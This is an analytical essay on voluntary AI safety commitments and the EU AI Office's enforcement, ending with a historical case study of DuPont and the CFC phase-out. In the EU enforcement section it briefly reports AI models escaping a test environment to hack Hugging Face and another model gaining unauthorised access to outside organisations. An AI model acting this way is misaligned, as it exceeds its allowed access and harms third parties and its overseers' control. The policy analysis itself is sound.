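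China signed in Paris but not in Seoul, while the United States signed in Seoul but not in Paris. Their companies' promises had not changed between the two summits. Attendance at summits is evidently a poor guide to what a government thinks of a particular safety measure.

### New Delhi and the rejection of global governance

The companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026 promised to publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use their systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to do more to test whether their models work well across languages and cultures, especially those of poorer countries.

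These can only loosely be called safety pledges, because they include no thresholds, no outside evaluation and no circumstances in which a company would hold a model back. The stated purpose of the multilingual testing was usefulness, though it has some bearing on safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in a language that was rare in its training data.

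Kratsios's speech in New Delhi is the fullest statement of the American position on international AI rules. He argued that governance should be local because it must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people", and that AI could not deliver a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He criticised the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name for keeping up an atmosphere of fear, and told other governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He had told the UN Security Council much the same in September 2025.

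In the speech, Kratsios objected to an international body setting the rules, not to standards as such. He said that earning the public's trust required policy frameworks, some of them regulatory, and he announced an American initiative to develop secure standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

He mentioned neither the companies' commitments nor the summit declaration, which the United States later endorsed. But he told delegates that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use America's leading AI platforms live outside the country, and he promised technology that would work with "local datasets, and local languages". Companies that test their models in Hindi or Swahili are improving the technology he was promoting.

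The endorsement of the declaration is harder to reconcile with the speech, since a non-binding text signed by dozens of governments is a fair example of a symbolic international effort. Courtesy to the host may partly explain the endorsement. The administration also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with India. Kratsios presented the country as a partner for American exports and said the Biden administration had relegated it to a second tier.

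### The pledge that Washington sponsored

On 29 September 2026 the US government itself convened companies to sign the White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six signatories had already signed the Seoul commitments.

Duball attributes the timing partly to a series of AI security incidents, especially a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and partly to calls from developers themselves to slow down. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack, and the New York Times reported that its executives had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier.

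Each company pledges to set up an internal safety team and adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers intended. The overseers must have enough authority to prevent models from breaking into other systems. Outside evaluators will assess each company, and an independent board-level committee will review the company's reports on how well the controls are working.

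In early December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* gives them as 31 December 2026 for the safety teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for the internal controls and review committees. LaCasse reports that the deadlines have been described as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Trump had called the original agreement "morally binding".

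The White House text is firmer than the Seoul text on outside evaluation. It calls for companies to have an evaluator in place by a given date, whereas the Seoul text calls for them only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". This is surprising, because the administration complains of excessive attention to safety, while the governments behind the Seoul text had organised a summit about it. However, the two accounts of the White House text mention no thresholds and no promise to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous.

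Government backing has not made the commitment enforceable either. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start". The White House has so far added a timetable and a task force that can ask whether companies have kept to it, which is more than most conveners of earlier pledges provided.

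### Who signed the Dumfries House Principles?

Some of the companies at the White House meeting had met King Charles III twelve days earlier. On 17 September he received leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss keeping AI under human control, as Gioino (2026) reported in *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Britain's AI minister attended. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed a text with the participants in confidential talks and published it at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

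Accounts differ on whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". The Ditchley Foundation, the convener, names no signatories in its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), but says the contributors included "participants" from those companies and Amazon. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says the principles were "developed with" the companies, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) says only that their representatives were "on hand" at the publication. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the principles have no list of signatories.

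The convener had good reason to advertise any signatures it had, so companies probably took part in the drafting and some then praised the result. OpenAI came closest to a formal endorsement when George Osborne, who runs its work with national governments, said that "we welcome" the principles. Hassabis said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values. Neither statement commits a company to do anything, and the only evidence of support from Amazon or Microsoft is that their staff were present. Dumfries House is therefore a weaker case than Seoul, where each company put its name to specific promises.

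### What the principles contain

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten headline principles. Several describe benefits, stating that AI drives human progress and can create fulfilling work and improve education for the young and the disadvantaged. Others set limits, stating that prudence at the frontier is "common sense", that those with power over AI should have to answer for it, and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The rest state that AI must serve people and the environment, that society should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and that all the principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds.

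Journalists overstated the remaining principle more often than the others. ABC News took it to mean that humans must always control the technology, and LaCasse wrote something similar. The headline's wording, "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", is narrower. It covers only the gravest decisions, and it concerns who answers for a decision rather than who makes it, so a hospital can be accountable for a diagnosis that no doctor checked.

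Thesis9, drawing on a report in Politico, describes the "practical implications" listed below each headline. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. Data centres that damage the environment, or that companies build without consulting the people nearby, may prove environmentally and politically unsustainable. Outsiders could notice a company's failure to meet any of these, especially the right of appeal, but the text sets no dates and nobody has the job of checking.

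### Has the US government responded?

ABC News, The Straits Times and LaCasse report no response from the US government, and there appears to have been none by 5 December, the day after publication. One day of silence doesn't establish the government's position, and even a longer silence would be hard to interpret, because the convener was a charity, the host was a constitutional monarch, and neither had asked Washington to endorse anything.

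Kratsios's speech suggests how the administration might respond. He described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for bureaucracy. The Dumfries House principles cover both subjects, with one about the environment and another about sharing burdens fairly. The administration could also object to the warning about data centres, since Kratsios boasted that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

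But the principles create no international body, and the Ditchley Foundation says it does not intend "to prescribe a regulatory system". An administration that dislikes global governance could leave them alone, or even welcome them as self-regulation.

### The White House and Dumfries House texts compared

Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI were involved in both the White House and Dumfries House texts within three months. Meta and xAI signed at the White House but are not among the companies named at Dumfries House, while Microsoft and Amazon are named only at Dumfries House.

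| Subject | White House Joint Commitment | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' role | Six signatories | Participants in drafting; no list of signatories |
| Safety inside the company | A safety team, and controls to monitor capabilities and alignment | AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design |
| Outside evaluation | Partnerships with third-party evaluators | No headline principle |
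| Accountability | Independent board-level committee reviews the controls | Humans accountable where stakes are ultimate; appeal to a human in the gravest decisions |
| Severe risks | Overseers able to stop models from hacking other systems | Prudence at the frontier; mention of "potential existential risks" |
| People who use AI or are affected by it | Not among the four points | Protection of children and vulnerable adults from manipulation |
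| Environment | Not among the four points | AI must serve the environment; warning about data centres |
| Work, education and fairness | Not among the four points | Three principles: fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education |
| Dates | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalties | None announced | None |

The White House text deals with how a company organises itself. In February 2027, an inspector could check whether the committee exists and whether an outside evaluator has a contract, though it would be harder to tell whether the committee does any good. The Dumfries House text covers far more of what AI might do to people, but much less of it is specific enough to check.

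A company could keep both, since neither requires it to break the other, and each may even depend on the other. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said in the foundation's announcement that engineers would have to put the principles into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being ready to intervene. The White House has asked six companies to set up much of what he listed.

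The word "prudence" is the most likely point of friction. The White House has also asked for careful testing, if that is all the word means. But it could mean that a company should slow down when it can't show that its next model is safe, which is close to the policy Trump rejected in September. Osborne's statement leans towards this second meaning, because he said developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". The published headline doesn't define the word, and companies may have agreed to it because they could do so even if they disagreed about pace.

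Both texts also largely leave companies to judge their own conduct. According to Thesis9, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep acting as if the decisions were theirs alone.

### Content or forum?

No foreign party convened the White House commitment, so it shows which safety measures the administration accepts when it has no objection to the forum. These clearly include internal controls and outside evaluation. American companies that promised these measures in Seoul are therefore not disagreeing with their government about the measures themselves, whatever the administration now thinks of AI safety summits.

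The reported terms of the White House commitment include no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop work on a dangerous model, and Trump has rejected a general slowdown. A company that abandoned a model to honour its Seoul pledge would be doing something its government has never endorsed and might well resent, particularly if a Chinese competitor carried on. This is the only part of the commitments where companies and the government may disagree over content, and the conflict is hypothetical until a company halts a model and the administration reacts. The disagreement over the European Union's code is more clearly about content, because Washington objects to the rules behind it.

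Zhipu later made similar promises at home, which suggests that it diverged from its government over the forum rather than the promises themselves. In New Delhi, the companies did not really diverge from Washington, because the United States opposed global governance and the companies had not promised any.

Dumfries House may involve both kinds of disagreement. The environmental and fairness principles conflict with what the administration has said elsewhere, but it has not applied those views to this text, and the companies' own commitment to it is uncertain. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, to obtain a global agreement on AI at its Manchester summit in November 2027. If he proposes a text there, the American government would have to accept or refuse it in its own name, and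 the companies that welcomed the King's principles would have to decide whether to support it.

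## What changes when a foreign regulator stands behind a voluntary code?

No company risks a fine by breaking the promises it made in Seoul or at the White House. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but the firms that sign it already have legal duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Breaking that law can cost them up to 3% of global turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

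### How the code and the law fit together

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Under Article 53, every such company must document its models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

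These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office, but it could not use its powers until a year later.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two correspond to Article 53 and the third to Article 55. A firm that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A firm that doesn't sign has the same duties but, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains, can show in another way how it meets them. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that such a firm compare its measures with the code's.

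The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act or for failing to answer a formal request for information, but not for breaking the code itself. Ignoring the code is not itself illegal, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest defence.

### What the safety chapter requires

The Safety and Security chapter starts with a safety framework, much like the one companies promised in Seoul. The company must finish it at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review the framework every year.

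The company must then assess each model for at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, usually by what a model can do, and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

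As in Seoul, each company sets its own thresholds, but it must justify them to the AI Office in a report on the model, normally by the day of release. It must also answer any questions the Office asks.

Qualified outsiders must evaluate the model in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip outside evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. This requirement is much firmer than the Seoul wording.

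Finally, the company must report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

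The company sends updates until it has resolved the incident, and then a final report within 60 days.

### Who signed, and why

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters, as did European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Meta signed none of them, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

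The signatories differed in their enthusiasm for the code. Anthropic said it advanced principles of transparency and safety that the company had long supported. Chatham House reported that Google's Kent Walker committed to signing but warned that the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". xAI endorsed the safety chapter but attacked the rest, calling the copyright rules overreach. Chatham House concluded that many firms preferred signing to risking non-compliance or damage to their reputations. That conclusion fits Google better than Anthropic, although Anthropic had less to change because it had already published its own safety framework.

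Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". In his statement, which Kroet quotes in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he complained of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Like a group of European chief executives, he feared that the rules would hold back AI development on the continent.

Kaplan was partly right that the code goes beyond the Act. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines in days. The code's requirement to hire outside evaluators is also more specific than anything in Article 55. But a company can hardly follow a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks without more detail, and the Act called for a code to provide it. A company that objects to the code's details can propose its own.

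Meta's refusal seems to reflect an objection to regulators with access to or power over its models, whichever government they work for, rather than loyalty to its home government. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its AI for federal review, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, described the company as the last holdout among major American developers. Meta did sign the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, neither of which carries a penalty.

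### The first investigations concern two signatories

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Shortly before that date, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

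On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately say whether the Commission had contacted them.

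The cases that have since become public involve two companies that signed the whole code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

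On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and pre-market testing, and lawyers told Euronews that the incidents therefore fall outside it. Bloomberg's sources thought they could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code covers testing more clearly than the Act does, because signatories agree to evaluate their models at chosen points during development as well as before release. But if the Act does not cover testing, the Commission cannot fine a signatory for breaking a promise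 about it.

The incidents also tested the reporting rules, and accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post. Both could be true if the notification came after the post.

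Enforcement depends on a small staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that autumn, three civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell and others, warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them.

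### American pressure on Brussels

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The administration had objected to the law behind the code well before that. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance called for an international regulatory regime that fosters AI "rather than strangles it".

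The United States has used trade to press the EU over its digital rules. After the two reached a trade deal in July 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not rule out more talks on what he called Europe's "attack on our tech companies". That November he went to Brussels and linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral AI. Most of these complaints were about digital taxes and the EU's laws on large online platforms, so they are only indirect evidence of pressure over the AI code.

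In a regulation adopted on 8 July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for "high-risk" AI. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and Mario Draghi had already called such rules onerous in his report on the EU's competitiveness.

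The amendment left intact the part of the law that American officials said firms were being forced to accept. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them, and it enlarged the AI Office's role. The Office now directly supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Those platforms and search engines include services run by Google and Meta.

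Virkkunen promised in the autumn of 2026 to keep enforcing the rules and seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. Her colleagues may be less certain. Uuk (2026), summarising a New York Times article in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, partly because of the possible geopolitical repercussions. Large fines for OpenAI and Anthropic would test its resolve much more than requests for information.

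### Were American firms forced to sign?

Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI chose to sign only one of the code's three chapters, so the American accusation is wrong if it means that firms had no alternative. It might still be right if the consequences of refusing were so severe that only a reckless company would accept them.

Signing had some practical benefits. A signatory got a ready-made method that the regulator had already accepted. According to Bertuzzi, it could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. The AI Office said that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Kroet reported that firms that did not sign could expect more inspections.

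There is little sign so far that staying out of the code has hurt Meta much. By early December 2026 nobody had reported a fine or a formal investigation of the company under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Meta has presumably spent money on showing separately that it complies, and the AI Office may have sent it questions. The Office's new powers over AI in large platforms apply equally to Google, which signed, so they are not a penalty for refusing. The Commission did open an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's policy on rival AI services in WhatsApp, but under competition law rather than the Act.

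Meta could still face greater consequences for not signing. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and it went first to two companies whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have drawn attention whether or not they had signed. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the largest possible fine would be about $6 billion. A signatory with the same revenue would face the same maximum but might have a better case for a smaller fine.

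The better evidence for the American complaint comes from how the AI Office treats firms that refuse to sign. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, found that the Office expects a provider to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is how the Office judges compliance, a company that refuses to sign avoids some of the procedure but still has to follow most of the code's substance. Meta would then be subject to the measures that Kaplan worried go beyond the Act, even though it never agreed to them.

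Even so, the legal obligation comes from the Act. The US government could fairly say that Europe forces American companies to assess their models for severe risks, just as it forces American carmakers to meet European crash standards. Companies had a real choice about whether to comply by signing the code, and refusing to sign has had fairly minor consequences so far. But they had to comply in some way unless they were willing to keep their models out of a market of about 450 million people.

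## Did chemical firms move ahead of their governments on the ozone layer?

In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, although a new treaty required only a cut of about half. It did so only after its government had spent over a year pressing for deeper cuts than the company wanted. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a case study from the business school INSEAD, calls the promise a "historical decision" that accelerated the industry's transformation. In the popular version of the story, according to Linden, DuPont was the "unwitting villain turned hero". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the company an award in 1990 for protecting the ozone layer.

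CFCs are cheap, stable compounds that neither burn nor poison people, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries that joined had to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20%, and then cut it by a further 30%. They also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Exemptions weakened the treaty, and an American campaigner said in the Los Angeles Times article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* that the net reduction would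 be only 35%.

### The promise of 1975

DuPont had first promised to stop making CFCs 13 years earlier, in a June 1975 advertisement quoted in the campaign paper *Du Pont*. The company offered to end production "should reputable evidence show" that the compounds endangered health by depleting ozone. It was the world's largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont set no standard for the evidence and named nobody to judge it, so it could decide for itself when it had to stop. AI companies kept a similar freedom in Seoul when they agreed to set their own risk thresholds.

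While the promise stood, DuPont lobbied Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. The first large company to act was a customer, Johnson Wax, which announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as aerosol propellants. Other consumer brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal government did not ban most aerosol uses until 1978. European governments rejected that approach, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. This gave DuPont good reason to prefer international limits to national ones.

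According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. When the EPA proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecasts of ozone loss and the incoming Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive", which was true as long as CFCs remained legal and cheap.

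### What DuPont supported in 1986

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to review the evidence in light of rising production. They found that continued growth in production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director also believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont waited for the Alliance to change its position, then announced its own change in September.

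In its statement, DuPont concluded that it "would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions" and supported a protocol under the United Nations, though it still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels. It thought substitutes could be sold in volume within about five years, but only if regulation or the market provided an incentive, which neither had done so far. The company was therefore asking governments to help create a market for substitutes. It asked for much less than a phase-out, since a limit on growth would have allowed production to continue at existing levels.

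Patent data give little support to European producers' suspicion that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with those on industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents on the substitutes appeared before the 1987 treaty. Afterwards they rose by about 400% on the main estimate and 135% on a more cautious one. The increase was gradual, but if companies had been hiding finished inventions, one would expect a burst of applications as soon as the treaty made them valuable. Chemists had known of most of the molecules for decades but lacked cheap ways of making them, equipment that could use them, and evidence that they were safe.

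### A divided government that still asked for more

By early 1987, the US government wanted far stricter limits on CFCs than DuPont did. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the State Department and the EPA wanted to cut CFCs by 95%. The National Security Council's paper setting out the American negotiating plan for that April included a freeze, a 20% cut, and later cuts of up to 50% and then 95% if the science supported them. The EPA wanted the transition to take about ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

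Several departments opposed the plan. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group that questioned the science and resisted any cut beyond 20%. Commerce Department officials doubted that a substitute existed. In a March 1987 list of questions, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024), they complained that the EPA's plans rested "precariously" on 134a, a "mysterious substance" whose supplier the agency would not name. A year later, 134a was DuPont's main hope for replacing CFCs in refrigerators.

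The president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, helped to settle the argument. In May 1987 it estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits around 100 times the costs, and that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. In June President Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA, overruling the dissenters. In instructions published by the National Security Archive (1987), he directed negotiators to seek a treaty in which the extra 30% cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the members voted to reverse it. He also directed them to seek trade restrictions so that American industry would not lose out to countries that stayed outside the treaty.

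Business support probably made Reagan's decision easier. Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, told TIME that the president was supportive, especially once it was clear that industry backed action and that alternatives had a market. But the threat of American regulation had helped produce that support. A 1987 memo published by the National Security Archive lists a court case that could force the EPA to act alone, bills in Congress for cuts of up to 95%, and a Senate resolution, passed by 80 votes to 2, that demanded at least a 50% reduction. DuPont faced either national rules or a treaty that would also bind its European rivals. It told Congress that year that there was no crisis calling for unilateral regulation, then supported the treaty.

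### European producers and their governments

European companies and governments mostly resisted controls together. In *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), a paper for that December's negotiations, the European Community pointed to its existing limit on production capacity and proposed to proceed in stages. The European chemical industry accepted limits on output only if they left room for growth.

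When talks in Vienna made little progress in February 1987, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, accused some participants of caring more about "short-term profits" than about the environment. He called a 20% cut "simply ridiculous". According to a New York Times report in the Reagan Library's files, West Germany was close to the American position and Britain was furthest from it. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations but declared its support soon after the signing.

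The British government was also slow to go further after DuPont's announcement. A week later, a member of parliament asked whether the environment secretary would meet ICI to discuss ending production, and a minister replied that he had "no plans to do so" (Hansard, 1988). That July, a motion in the House of Commons supported the treaty and encouraged industry to reduce its use of CFCs voluntarily "to the maximum possible extent" (Hansard, 1988). By October the government wanted a worldwide cut of at least 85%, according to a later parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1988).

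The best European parallel to DuPont is Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer. It endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. In April 1989 it set 1995 as its target. The German government then adopted a plan to reduce use by 95% by the same year, but did not rule out all production. Hoechst was slightly ahead of its government, though it was following parliament's lead. CFCs brought in only 0.5% of its turnover, and it was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones.

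### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert refused on 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". DuPont could apparently keep that commitment while producing CFCs indefinitely.

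On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the long term. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed told the head of DuPont's CFC division that CFC production would have to nearly stop for the ozone layer to recover. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

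DuPont's promise was conditional and had no binding date. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, that the company expected to phase out most CFCs by the "end of the century" if it could find safe substitutes and a way to make them commercially. Still, no law required DuPont to go beyond the EPA's December proposal, which the newspaper described in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The agency had proposed cutting production to half of 1986 levels by 1998, in line with the treaty.

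### The commercial case for a phase-out

CFCs were an unattractive business by the mid-1980s. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. In 1987 CFCs accounted for only 2% of DuPont's revenue, so giving them up did not threaten the company. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs. At five times the price, it could have matched its CFC revenue with a fifth of the volume, though the substitutes also cost more to make.

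Making the substitutes required complex processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few large companies could afford. DuPont spent over $30 million looking for alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest such programme in the industry, according to Falkner. Customers were likely to accept higher prices because the CFCs in a refrigerator or air conditioner were a small part of its cost. But nobody would buy the more expensive substitutes while CFCs were still on sale, so the new market depended on regulation.

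The treaty could also raise profits from the old chemicals by making them scarce. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an EPA projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion. Congress took back part of this windfall with a tax in 1990.

DuPont was still taking a risk. When it made its announcement, it expected safety tests on 134a to take at least five years, and another promising compound had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A competitor could have reached the market first. Some of the risks materialised. Congress restricted HCFCs, transitional substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do, and many electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without buying a replacement from DuPont.

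### Profit, technology or science?

DuPont's managers gave a scientific explanation for the decision, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week it was made. The timing partly supports them, since the company changed its mind within days of a major scientific report. The business case for the promise would have been almost as strong three weeks earlier, when Heckert turned the senators down.

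Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's managers did not need to discuss money that week because they had settled the commercial question in 1986, when they realized that a cap on production would eventually lead to a phase-out and create a market for substitutes. The new findings made stricter regulation likely, so the company could announce early, take the credit and warn customers to prepare. An ICI executive was also unimpressed, and remarked that everyone already knew CFCs would eventually disappear.

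Falkner doubts that the science alone dictated the decision. The panel's report prescribed no policy, and DuPont could have defended the treaty as a reasonable precaution, as most CFC users did. He also rejects a purely economic account, because the producers had fought regulation for over ten years and ended up with an outcome that was only second-best for them. He instead points to what he calls technological power. Governments had no research programmes of their own to replace CFCs, so they depended on companies to tell them what was feasible and how soon. Once DuPont endorsed a full phase-out, other companies found it much harder to argue that one was impossible.

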